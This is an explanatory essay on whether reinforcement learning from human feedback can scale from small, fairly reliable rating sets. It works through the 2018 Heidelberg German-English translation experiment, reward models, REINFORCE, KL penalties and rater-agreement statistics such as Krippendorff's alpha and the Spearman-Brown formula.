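# Can reinforcement learning for language systems scale from small amounts of fairly reliable human feedback?

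## The claim and the ideas it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a score for it, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's opinions of the output, usually through a second model trained to predict those opinions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT to RLHF and describes it as one of several stages in training today's large language models.

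Machine translation was one of the first language tasks on which researchers tried the idea. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected human ratings of 800 machine translations from German into English, trained a model to predict such ratings, and used its predictions to improve the translation system. The system gained a little over one point on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on word overlap with a reference translation. They concluded that "RL is possible even from small amounts of fairly reliable human feedback" and saw "a great potential for applications at larger scale".

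The first half of that conclusion is modest, since one success is enough to show that something is possible. The second half is a forecast. Its reasoning is that the dataset was tiny by the standards of machine translation, so a gain from it suggests that more data would bring larger gains.

### Policies, rewards and bandit feedback

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. For a translation system, the input x is a German sentence and the possible outputs y are all the English sentences the system could produce. The probability of output y given input x is written π(y | x). It depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, which training changes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, that a policy is what statisticians call a conditional distribution.

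A reward is a number that expresses how good an output is. In chess or Go, the rules determine it. Translation has no comparable rules, because most sentences have many correct translations and competent readers differ over which is best.

Translation is simpler than a game in one respect. A game is a long chain of moves, each of which changes the position, whereas in translation one input leads to one output and one reward, and then a new input arrives. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever sees what it pays but never learns what the other levers would have paid. Bandit feedback is likewise a rating of only the output shown, with no correct answer and no rating of the alternatives. Users of an online translator can give little else. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a Heidelberg University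 blog post of July 2019, Riezler compared the system to a translation student whose teacher mostly marks the work without supplying the right version.

Such feedback carries much less information than an ordinary training example. With a 25-word reference translation, the system can compare its prediction with the right word at each of 25 positions. A rating of two out of five is one number for the whole sentence, so the system needs many examples to work out which words lowered the rating.

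Judgements come in two main forms. A rating scores one output on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. A comparison records which of two outputs a person prefers. The term "bandit" fits comparisons slightly loosely, because the person sees two outputs instead of one. Every other possible output still goes unjudged.

Human judgements are also scarce. The translation system that Kreutzer and colleagues set out to improve had learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs, roughly 7,400 for every translation that people rated. Translated text accumulates because institutions need it for their own purposes, but a judgement of a machine's output exists only if somebody makes one. Collecting judgements for large language models is still expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small. Judgements also work best when they concern outputs from the current family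 of models, so a dataset gathered for last year's system is less useful for this year's.

The three authors nonetheless considered ratings easier to collect than reference translations, which take skill and time to write, whereas a non-professional can rate a sentence quickly. They hoped that having many ratings would make up for how weak a signal each one gives. The method's appeal therefore depended on large numbers of ratings from the start, even though the experiment used few.

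### From judgements to a better policy

The procedure starts from a policy that already works tolerably well and has three steps. People judge some of its outputs, a reward model learns to imitate the judgements, and the policy trains against the reward model. (The 2018 paper's term for a reward model is "reward estimator".)

For ratings, the second step is ordinary regression. Let rᵢ be the human rating of translation i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let r̂ᵢ be the model's prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average squared error over n translations as small as possible:

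L = (1/n) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)²

If people rated a translation 0.75 and the model predicts 0.5, that item adds 0.0625 to the sum, and an error twice as large would add four times as much.

Comparisons supply no target number, so they need a bridge from scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r and that people choose the higher-scoring output more often, though not always:

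P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With equal scores the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. When several people had compared the same two translations, Kreutzer and colleagues used the share who preferred each one as the target. A 60–40 split therefore moves the two scores towards a gap of about 0.4, so disagreement among raters helps show how close the two translations are.

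The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore reveal only relative rewards. A person who prefers A to B may be choosing between two excellent translations or two terrible ones. Ratings distinguish these cases, provided that raters use the scale in the same way.

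The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. Its goal is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here E stands for an average over the inputs x and over the outputs y that the policy produces for them. Nobody can compute this average exactly, since the number of possible sentences is astronomical. An algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates from samples how to raise it. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the parameters change by

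Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled output more probable. The number α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, typically the average reward so far. Suppose the average is 0.6. A translation that scores 0.8 gets a push of +0.2 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.5 gets −0.1 and becomes less likely. Without the baseline, both would be pushed upwards by similar amounts, and noise would make the difference between them much harder to learn. Subtracting b does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, so pushing every output by the same amount cancels out on average.

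The gradient of the expected reward is the sum over outputs of r(y) · ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ log π(y), this sum is the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y) over outputs generated by the policy, so the update can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm uses only the reward's numerical value, so it works the same way whether the reward comes from a formula, a neural network or a person.

The human ratings could go straight into this update without a reward model, but then only the 800 rated translations would ever receive a reward. A reward model can score as many new translations as training requires. Riezler argued for training one first because predicting what people think of a translation is arguably easier than translating, and the trained model can then provide unlimited feedback. However, a million scores from the reward model contain no more human opinion than the original ratings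 did, and if the model has learned that opinion incorrectly, the error will recur throughout its scores.

For this reason most versions of RLHF limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and an old policy Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

If a sentence has only two possible translations and the old policy gives each 50 per cent, a new policy with a 60–40 split has a KL divergence of 0.02 from the old one, and a policy with a 90–10 split has a divergence of 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The 2018 objective had no such term. Kreutzer and colleagues instead made the system sample translations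 close to its own first choice, for much the same reason, which was to keep it away from sentences unlike any that the reward model had learned to score.

These techniques are still in use. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and trains a language model with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL term. Its basic reward signal is the estimated probability that one response beats another, minus one half, with the one half serving as the baseline. Other methods merge the second and third steps. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model and found the results uncompetitive with their own method. This gives some support to the 2018 design, although their system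 is very different.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for the 2018 forecast runs as follows.

1. People can judge outputs reliably enough for a machine to learn from them.
2. A reward model can learn from few judgements and generalise to outputs that nobody has judged.
3. Training the policy against that reward model improves its real quality, and does so because of the human feedback.
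4. What works at small scale carries over to large scale.

Therefore reinforcement learning from human feedback has great potential at larger scale.

Kreutzer and colleagues present the first three premises as a chain in which reliable judgements make for a better reward model, and a better reward model makes for a better translation system. They reported measurements for each link. They supported the fourth premise by pointing to the small size of their dataset, which is much weaker support. One dataset size gives one point on the learning curve, which relates the quality of the policy to the number of judgements used in training. Beyond that point the curve could keep rising, flatten out, or fall. Its shape was still unsettled eight years later, when Asghari and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a systematic understanding of how RLHF performance scales with the quantity of preference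 data "remains elusive".

The earlier premises are also open to question. In the first, reliability means that judgements agree, either between raters or when one rater sees the same item twice. Reliable judgements may still not be valid, meaning that they may not measure the quality one wants to improve. For example, raters could agree perfectly in preferring smooth English that mistranslates the German. Collecting more judgements helps with unreliability because random errors tend to cancel in an average, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. What counts as "enough" in the first premise therefore depends on how many judgements one can collect and what kind of mistakes they contain.

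The third premise is that a translation system scores higher after training and that human feedback caused the gain. The first part may well be true, but showing the second requires a comparison with similar training that lacks the feedback. This matters for the forecast because, if something else produced the gain, there is no reason to expect more feedback to increase it.

### Three meanings of "larger scale"

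The fourth premise is also ambiguous, because at least three different things can grow.

The simplest measure of scale is the number of judgements, which can grow in two ways. People can judge more outputs, which gives the reward model a wider range of cases, or more people can judge each output, which makes each score less noisy. The figure of 800 in the 2018 study counts translations, and the number of judgements was higher because several people rated the same items.

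A developer can also scale up optimisation by keeping the human judgements and the reward model fixed and training the policy for more steps or with a weaker KL penalty. This adds computation but no new human judgements. It risks over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then declines.

Finally, the method can extend to new raters, new kinds of text and new tasks. A few university students with good German and English rated the translations in 2018. A commercial service would get its ratings from customers, whose attention would be on other things.

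Researchers sometimes also use "scale" to mean the size of the models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) varied model size along with data and training method. It reports that larger policy models benefited less from RLHF, and that the gains from additional data and computation soon became limited. Those results describe the training recipes of that time, but they are a reason to check which quantity increased in any claim about scaling.

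A study of ratings from the online marketplace eBay shows how the meanings of scale differ. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used five-star ratings that shoppers had given to Spanish translations of English product titles. There were about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, some 87 times as many rated translations as in the Heidelberg experiment. The eBay study was therefore far larger in the first sense of scale, but learning from its ratings produced no significant improvement, whereas the Heidelberg experiment succeeded. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues attributed the failure to unreliable ratings. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the language pair and the texts (most of the eBay titles were strings of keywords), so comparing them cannot establish the cause. The comparison does show that we cannot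 assume 69,000 translations rated by shoppers will help more just because 800 rated translations helped. The eBay study came first, so Kreutzer and Riezler knew its result when they made their forecast, and it was one of their main reasons for finding out what more reliable ratings could do.

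## The 2018 translation experiment behind the claim

After eBay's ratings disappointed them, the Heidelberg researchers wanted an experiment in which they controlled how they collected feedback, according to *Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University.

Kreutzer and colleagues chose domain adaptation as their task, which means taking a system that has learned from one kind of text and making it better at another. They started with a German-English system trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs and tried to make it better at translating TED talks. The starting system scored 27.0 BLEU on a test set of 6,750 sentences from the talks.

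They also built a second system by training the first one further on 153,000 TED sentences with reference translations. It scored 34.3, which they treated as the upper limit of what human feedback could achieve. The second system also produced half of the translations that people later rated.

### Choosing and rating the translations

Both systems translated sentences from the TED collection, so each German sentence had two English versions. The researchers removed identical pairs and kept sentences whose reference translation was roughly 20 to 40 words long. They scored every version with chrF, an automatic measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. They then selected the 400 pairs with the largest difference in chrF and the smallest difference in length.

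Selecting pairs with a large difference in chrF made judging easier than it would be in ordinary use. When asked afterwards what had been difficult, raters who had compared translations mentioned pairs that were similar, or similarly bad, and the selection removes many of these. A live service that relies on user feedback can't filter pairs this way, because chrF needs a reference translation and the service has none. Two versions of a sentence from one system also often differ by only a few words. The selection probably helped with single ratings too, since a batch that mixes good and bad translations gives raters clearer cases than a batch of middling ones. Kreutzer's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), similarly concludes that reliability "largely depends on the selection of pairs of translations".

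The judgements are public in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* collection, and they show how far the selection helped. One German sentence is an instruction to make the sound of the wind and blow something away. All 14 raters preferred the English version with "blow it away" to the one with "go away". Another pair concerns how hard it is to think clearly about well-being. One version leaves out "clearly", yet the raters split seven to six, with one undecided. The raters were unanimous on only two of the first 36 pairs in the released file of comparisons. Evidently, people did not always notice or agree about the difference between two translations with a large gap in chrF.

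The raters were university students with fluent or native German and English. Sixteen of them saw the 800 translations one at a time, in shuffled order, each with its German original, and rated them from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen others saw the 400 pairs and chose the better version or "no preference". Nobody saw a reference translation, because users of a real system would not have one. A quarter of the items appeared twice to check whether each rater was consistent, so each person gave 1,000 ratings or made 500 comparisons.

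### The reward model and its extra data

Some raters give mostly fours and others mostly twos, so the researchers first put the ratings on a common scale by measuring each one relative to that rater's own average. They then averaged each translation's ratings across raters and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The reward model therefore learned from one number per translation, based on up to 16 people's ratings.

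The model was a small neural network by later standards, and it took the German sentence and the English translation as input, each split into word fragments. A layer of 700 pattern detectors, each spanning 2 to 15 fragments, scanned both sentences side by side. The network kept each detector's strongest response and combined these responses into a single score.

Such a network can easily memorise 800 examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. To prevent this, the researchers added examples that didn't need human ratings. They took 10,000 German sentences from the general training data, had the general system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 automatically with a sentence-level version of BLEU. Each small training batch had an 80 per cent chance of coming from this automatic set and a 20 per cent chance of coming from the human ratings, a split they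 chose by trying different values.

The human ratings thus supplied about one batch in five. There were so few of them that the model still trained on each human-rated translation about 28 times as often as on each automatically scored one.

In the thesis, Kreutzer says the extra data was also meant to keep the reward model in line with BLEU. In the eBay study, the learned reward had behaved very differently from BLEU, and training against it had not raised BLEU scores. The remedy makes sense, but it complicates the result because the reward model learned a mixture of human opinion and BLEU, and BLEU was then the main test of the finished system. The authors reported no run with a reward model trained only on the 90,000 automatic examples.

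The experiment compared the reward model's scores with translation edit rate (TER) on 1,314 translations that the model had not seen. TER is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the length of the reference, so lower is better. A good reward model should therefore rank translations in the opposite order to TER. The experiment measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when two rankings are exact opposites and 0 when they are unrelated.

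The model that learned from human ratings reached −0.22. Another model, trained as a benchmark, learned from simulated ratings of the same 800 translations, with an automatic score against the reference replacing the raters' average. It reached −0.26. The models that learned from comparisons reached only −0.13, whether the comparisons were human or simulated.

These correlations are weak. Squaring −0.22 gives 0.05, so the reward model's ranking accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the TER ranking. Kreutzer and colleagues called the correlations relatively low and suspected that the models had overfitted the small dataset. The simulated result supports their suspicion. Replacing human raters with a perfectly consistent automatic score improved the correlation only slightly, so inconsistent ratings can't have been the main problem.

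The test is limited because TER measures closeness to one reference translation, and a reward model might predict people's opinions well but TER badly. The researchers held back no human ratings, so the experiment did not directly measure how well the model predicted people's opinions of new translations.

### Training the translation system

The simplest way to use the ratings is to train the policy on them directly, with no reward model. For H rated translations, this method maximises

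R = (1/H) · Σ r(y) · p̄(y | x)

where r(y) is the average human rating and p̄(y | x) is the policy's probability for the translation, divided by the sum of its probabilities for all the translations in the same batch. The division is important. Ratings between 0 and 1 are never negative, so without it the policy could raise R by making every rated translation more probable, including the poor ones. With the division, one translation's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink, and R rises most when the highly rated ones gain.

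A reward model also let the policy learn from translations that nobody had rated. The policy produced five translations of each German sentence, the reward model scored them, and a REINFORCE-style update with a running-average baseline made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

However, the policy had little room to explore. A translation system builds a sentence one word fragment at a time and gives each candidate fragment a probability. The experiment used a fixed sampling temperature of 0.5, which has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the policy samples them 69 and 31 per cent of the time. A 90–10 split becomes roughly 99–1. Unusual choices nearly disappear over a sentence of 25 words.

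This kept the policy to the kind of sentence that the reward model had learned to score, but it also limited the policy to improvements close to what it already did. Kreutzer and colleagues found that temperature and learning rate (the size of each update) were the two most critical settings. They tuned both on a separate development set of TED sentences with reference translations.

### The results

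The table shows BLEU on the TED test set. In the simulated column, automatic scores against the reference translations take the place of people.

| Training after the general system | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged ratings used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
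| Clean reward for every sampled translation | not applicable | 32.5 |
| Supervised training on TED references | 34.3 (no feedback) | 34.3 (no feedback) |

The main gain, 1.1 points, came from the reward model that learned from human ratings. The gain was statistically significant, and three training runs with different random starting points gave almost identical scores. Two other automatic measures, METEOR and BEER, also rose. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters left the score at 28.1.

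In the run that reached 32.5, the policy received an accurate automatic score for every translation it sampled, with no limit on how many. This added 5.5 points. The human feedback added 1.1 points, which is one fifth of that gain and about 15 per cent of the 7.3 points from supervised training.

Most of the shortfall came from having few ratings. A reward model that learned from 800 clean, simulated ratings gained 1.2 points, which was 4.3 less than the gain with unlimited clean scores. Replacing the simulated ratings with human ones reduced the gain by another 0.1. The rows for direct training and for comparisons show no loss from using human ratings. This is the experiment's best support for the forecast of greater gains at larger scale. If the shortage of ratings reduced the gains so much more than their noise did, collecting more ratings looks like the obvious remedy.

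There are reasons to be careful with that inference. The 4.3 points include the effect of any errors the reward model would have made even with plenty of data, and results from a single dataset size cannot separate those from errors caused by having too little data. The human and simulated reward models also shared the same 90,000 automatic examples, which may partly explain why they performed so similarly. The 32.5 came from scores that compared each translation with its TED reference, much as the final test did, but people rate whether a translation is good, not whether it resembles one particular reference. Even a million ratings might therefore not bring the BLEU score to 32.5, and people could still prefer a system that fell short of it.

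Ratings also worked better than comparisons in this experiment, although many researchers had assumed the opposite. In the thesis, Kreutzer attributes this to each comparison covering two translations but giving only their relative quality. The model that learned from comparisons also had fewer examples, with 400 pairs against 800 rated translations.

### How small the dataset was

The 800 translations covered only 400 different German sentences, but many people judged each translation. In the released comparisons, all 14 raters judged each of the first 36 pairs, which means that they judged the same items and did not divide them up. On the conference poster for the study, Kreutzer and colleagues reported about 15 ratings per translation. If all 16 people in the rating task rated all 1,000 items, they gave 16,000 ratings, or 12,800 without the repeats.

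The eBay study had 87 times as many rated translations but only about nine times as many ratings (148,000 versus 16,000). An eBay title had about two ratings on average, whereas a TED translation had up to 16, or 32 if it came up twice. The Heidelberg result is therefore evidence about a small number of translations that many people rated. We can't infer from it what 800 translations with one rating each would achieve.

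The human ratings were also a small part of the data that the whole procedure used:

| Data | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rated translations | 800 (up to 16,000 ratings) | Training the reward model |
| Automatically scored translations | 90,000 | Training the reward model |
| TED translations for tuning | 1,200 | Choosing the reward model's settings |
| TED development sentences with references | 6,969 | Choosing the policy's settings and when to stop training |
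| TED training sentences with references | 153,000 | Training the second system, which wrote half of the rated translations |
| General sentence pairs | 5.9 million | Training the original policy |

Any company that wants to improve a translation system already has some of this support, because it has the system and the data that produced it, and can easily generate automatic scores from that data. It may not have an equivalent of the TED references. The reason for learning from ratings was that reference translations in the new domain might not exist, but the experiment used them to select the pairs, build the second system and decide when to stop training. A team without references would need substitutes. For example, it could have a few hundred sentences translated for tuning and let people rate whatever the original system produced. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would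 remain with such substitutes.

### What the experiment did not test

Kreutzer and colleagues trained on only one quantity of ratings. Repeating the training with 200 or 400 translations would have required no new raters and given a first idea of the learning curve. They also did not vary the number of raters per translation to find out whether 16 were necessary. They used one language pair, one direction of translation, one kind of text and one design of translation system. German and English are also a favourable case, because millions of sentence pairs are available for the initial training and a German university has plenty of bilingual students.

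The researchers collected the ratings once, before training, and did not ask people to rate the improved system's output for another round of training. It is therefore unclear whether further rounds would add to the gain. The results for the trained policies cover only TED talks, so it is also unclear whether the adaptation made their translations of other texts worse. Supervised training on TED references did have this effect, lowering BLEU on the general test set from 27.2 to 26.3.

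No people evaluated the result, which is the study's most surprising omission. The study used human ratings to train the system but measured success by overlap with reference translations. Kreutzer acknowledged this mismatch in the thesis and attributed it to cost. Ideally, people would have judged every trained system with the same interface used to collect the training ratings. That would have required many additional ratings, because there were several systems to compare and the raters varied so much.

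It is unknown whether readers would have noticed the improvement of 1.1 BLEU, from 27.0 to 28.1, and the study's own ratings give little basis for converting BLEU points into human preference. In one analysis in the thesis, Kreutzer put the verdicts from both tasks on a scale from −1, for preferring the general system's version, to 1, for preferring the TED-trained system's version. The estimated overall preference was 0.03, barely on the side of the TED-trained system, although that system led by 7.3 BLEU on the test set. This number doesn't measure the overall difference between the two systems, because the 400 pairs were specially selected and included some in which the general system had done better.

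### How the authors restated the claim

In a July 2019 post on the Heidelberg University blog, Riezler understated the size of the dataset, attributing the gain to "only 800 cardinal user judgements". There were 800 translations but thousands of judgements, and these came from recruited students, not users of a translation service. Riezler also argued more broadly that first learning a reward model dealt with three recognised obstacles to reinforcement learning outside games, namely limited samples, an enormous number of possible outputs and the lack of a well-defined reward.

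In a thesis submitted in January 2020, Kreutzer repeated the forecast of great potential at larger scale, but with conditions. Small amounts of five-point feedback can improve a translation system if the ratings have "a certain level of reliability" and the system learns from them through a reward model. Kreutzer left open how reliability generally relates to the size of the improvement, and warned that even reliable ratings might be inaccurate and mislead the system. The closing chapter is even more cautious about commercial use. Kreutzer suggested there that companies might find it safer to use feedback to assess a system, and then to select rated examples for ordinary supervised training, than to update the system directly from the ratings.

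In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) described the training data as "only a few hundred cardinal user judgments". They still recommended learning a reward model first and called the approach promising, but added that nobody had yet measured how much bias a reward model introduces, or how much noise it removes, when it replaces people's own ratings.

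## When human feedback is reliable enough to learn from

The phrase "fairly reliable" is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic Kreutzer and colleagues used to measure how well their raters agreed. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, where several readers sort the same texts into categories and researchers need to know how far to trust the result. The 2018 ratings had a low alpha by the usual standards of that field, but the translation system still improved. This is possible because some kinds of rating error, though not all, cancel out over many ratings.

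### How alpha works

A raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because people who answer at random still agree some of the time. Alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred, Dₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means the raters disagreed more than chance would explain.

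*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with two raters and ten items. Suppose 1 stands for an acceptable translation and 0 for an unacceptable one. The table shows how many items received each combination of ratings.

| | Owen answers 0 | Owen answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg answers 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg answers 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen differ on four items out of ten, so Dₒ is 0.40. Their 20 answers include 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two answers drawn at random from those 20 differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. It is low even though they agree on 60 per cent of the items, because two people who mostly answer 0 would agree nearly that often without looking at the translations.

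Alpha can weight each disagreement on a five-point scale by the square of its size, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Kreutzer and colleagues used this version for the ratings, and they used a version meant for ranked answers for the comparisons.

### The agreement of the 2018 raters

The ratings had an alpha of 0.23 and the comparisons 0.24. Standardising the ratings to a common scale raised their alpha to 0.28, because some of the apparent disagreement had come from people using different parts of the scale. This increase was the only statistically significant difference among the three figures.

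Social scientists customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard the rest. By that rule, they would have discarded all the data from the Heidelberg students. But the rule is meant for research in which people draw conclusions directly from the coded data, and the right minimum depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. A learning algorithm doesn't depend on any single judgment in this way.

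Alpha between raters can also be low either because people hold different opinions of a translation or because each person is inconsistent. The items that appeared twice help to tell these causes apart, because they show how well each rater agreed with themselves. The average alpha within a rater was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, but this difference was not statistically significant, and individuals varied widely.

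A rater's consistency across two viewings reflects both the opinion they share with others and any lasting opinion of their own. For standardised ratings, these figures suggest that the shared part accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation and the lasting personal part for another 12 (40 minus 28), while the remaining 60 per cent changed from one viewing to the next. For comparisons, the split is roughly 24, 27 and 49. The changeable part was the largest in both tasks, and it may be larger still, because raters who remembered their earlier answers would have seemed more consistent than they were. Averaging removes this part easily. Averaging over many people also removes the personal part, but where that part reflects lasting differences of value, the average may not suit anyone in particular.

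Some translations were also harder to judge than others. Raters tended to agree about obvious mistakes, such as over-literal phrasing, and to disagree about omissions. One of the most disputed translations got the first of two German sentences right but left out the second, which a rater concentrating on the English would not notice.

Neither kind of agreement shows that the ratings are valid. If all 16 students had overlooked omissions, their alpha would have been higher, but a system trained on their ratings would not have learned to avoid omissions.

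### What averaging does to reliability

The 2018 reward model learned from averaged ratings, and an average is more reliable than the ratings that go into it.

The size of this effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a translation's shared score, which has variance V across translations, and an independent error with variance N. The reliability of one rating is the share of its variance that comes from the shared score:

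ρ = V / (V + N)

Averaging k ratings leaves V unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

ρₖ = V / (V + N/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on judgements of how similar two words are. They had 13 people rate each of 353 word pairs, then collected a second round of ratings in the same way. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed with an alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 agreed with an alpha of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 the formula gives. They complain that researchers who train or test systems on averaged ratings usually report only the reliability of a single rating, and so understate the quality of their data.

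For the 2018 study, with 16 raters and an alpha of 0.28, the formula gives 16 × 0.28 / (1 + 15 × 0.28), or 0.86, which is above Krippendorff's stricter threshold. The table extends the calculation to the study's other figures. The calculation assumes that alpha estimates ρ, that every rater judged every item, and that the raters' errors were independent.

| Feedback in the 2018 study | Alpha for one judgement | Raters | Predicted reliability of the average |
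|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, raw | 0.23 | 16 | 0.83 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 16 | 0.86 |
| Standardised ratings, inconsistent raters dropped | 0.51 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 14 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons, inconsistent raters dropped | 0.39 | 5 | 0.76 |

If each translation had 15 ratings, as the conference poster indicated, the figure for standardised ratings is 0.85 instead of 0.86. Either figure fits the simulation, in which perfectly consistent ratings gained only 0.1 BLEU more than human ones because there was little inconsistency left to remove.

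The table helps to explain why dropping the raters who agreed least with themselves left the translation system at 28.1 BLEU, even though alpha for the ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Dropping them left half as many raters to average over, so the reliability of the averages rose only from 0.86 to 0.89. The reward model's correlation with translation edit rate also improved only slightly, from −0.22 to −0.23.

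For comparisons, keeping only 5 of the 14 raters should have made the averages less reliable, and the reward model got slightly worse (from −0.131 to −0.126, a difference too small to mean much by itself). The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether reliability matters, but it suggests that a team with many raters gains little by dropping the inconsistent ones, as long as their errors are random.

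Kreutzer and colleagues also tried removing the translations that raters disagreed on most. This raised alpha to 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons while keeping at least 70 per cent of the items. However, discarding disagreements naturally raises agreement, and a live system has to translate the difficult sentences too.

### Why volume makes up for random errors

Random rating errors can cancel out when many people rate the same translation, or when ratings cover many different translations, because a reward model learns patterns that recur across them. If raters tend to mark down translations with a missing verb, the model can learn this tendency even if each translation has only one, unreliable rating.

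A comparison between outputs A and B shows how much volume is necessary. Let the correct label t be +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better, and suppose that raters give the wrong answer at random in a share q of cases. The average recorded label is then

(1 − q) · t + q · (−t) = (1 − 2q) · t

Every real effect in the data shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. The random scatter of the labels hardly changes, since each one is still either +1 or −1. To recover the true size of an effect, one must divide by 1 − 2q, and this magnifies the scatter as well. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². Since variance falls in proportion to the number of labels, n noisy labels are worth about

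n · (1 − 2q)²

clean ones.

Suppose people truly prefer translations with a certain feature 60 per cent of the time, and a developer wants to detect this preference from 1,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the preference is 10 percentage points above an even split, more than six times the sampling error of about 1.6 points. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the recorded preference drops to 55 per cent, only about three times the sampling error above an even split. With 4,000 such labels, the sampling error halves, and the preference is about as easy to detect as with 1,000 clean ones.

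| Wrong answers, q | How often two raters agree | Alpha | Clean labels that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 640 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 250 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0 |

Two raters who err independently with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q). If the two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50 per cent and alpha equals (1 − 2q)². Under these assumptions, each noisy label is worth alpha clean ones. With an alpha of 0.24, as in the 2018 comparisons, a developer needs about four times as many labels as if they were clean. The same conversion applies to the agreement rates of preference datasets. If two raters choose the same answer 75 per cent of the time, alpha is 0.5 and each label is worth half a clean one.

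The calculation is approximate and works best for weak effects, where a single label provides little information. It also assumes that errors are equally likely on all items, whereas real raters mostly disagree about close pairs, where choosing the wrong output does less harm. On the other hand, a neural network can memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out, especially when it has few examples.

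### Why volume doesn't make up for shared errors

Now suppose that all raters lean the same way. Each rating is the true quality plus a shared bias b plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average squared error of the mean of n ratings is

b² + σ²/n

Only the second term depends on n. With a random error of 1 point and a bias of 0.3 points, the typical error of an average is 0.39 points for 16 ratings and 0.30 for either 1,600 or a million. Bias is harmless if it applies equally to every translation, because subtracting the average reward removes it. It does damage when it varies with the kind of output, for example when raters reward fluent mistranslations. Judging more translations doesn't help in that case, because the bias recurs in each of them and the reward model learns it as part of quality.

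Alpha can't reveal this problem, since an error that everyone makes counts as agreement. The Spearman-Brown figure of 0.86 has the same limitation, because it measures how precisely the averages captured whatever the students had in common, including shared mistakes.

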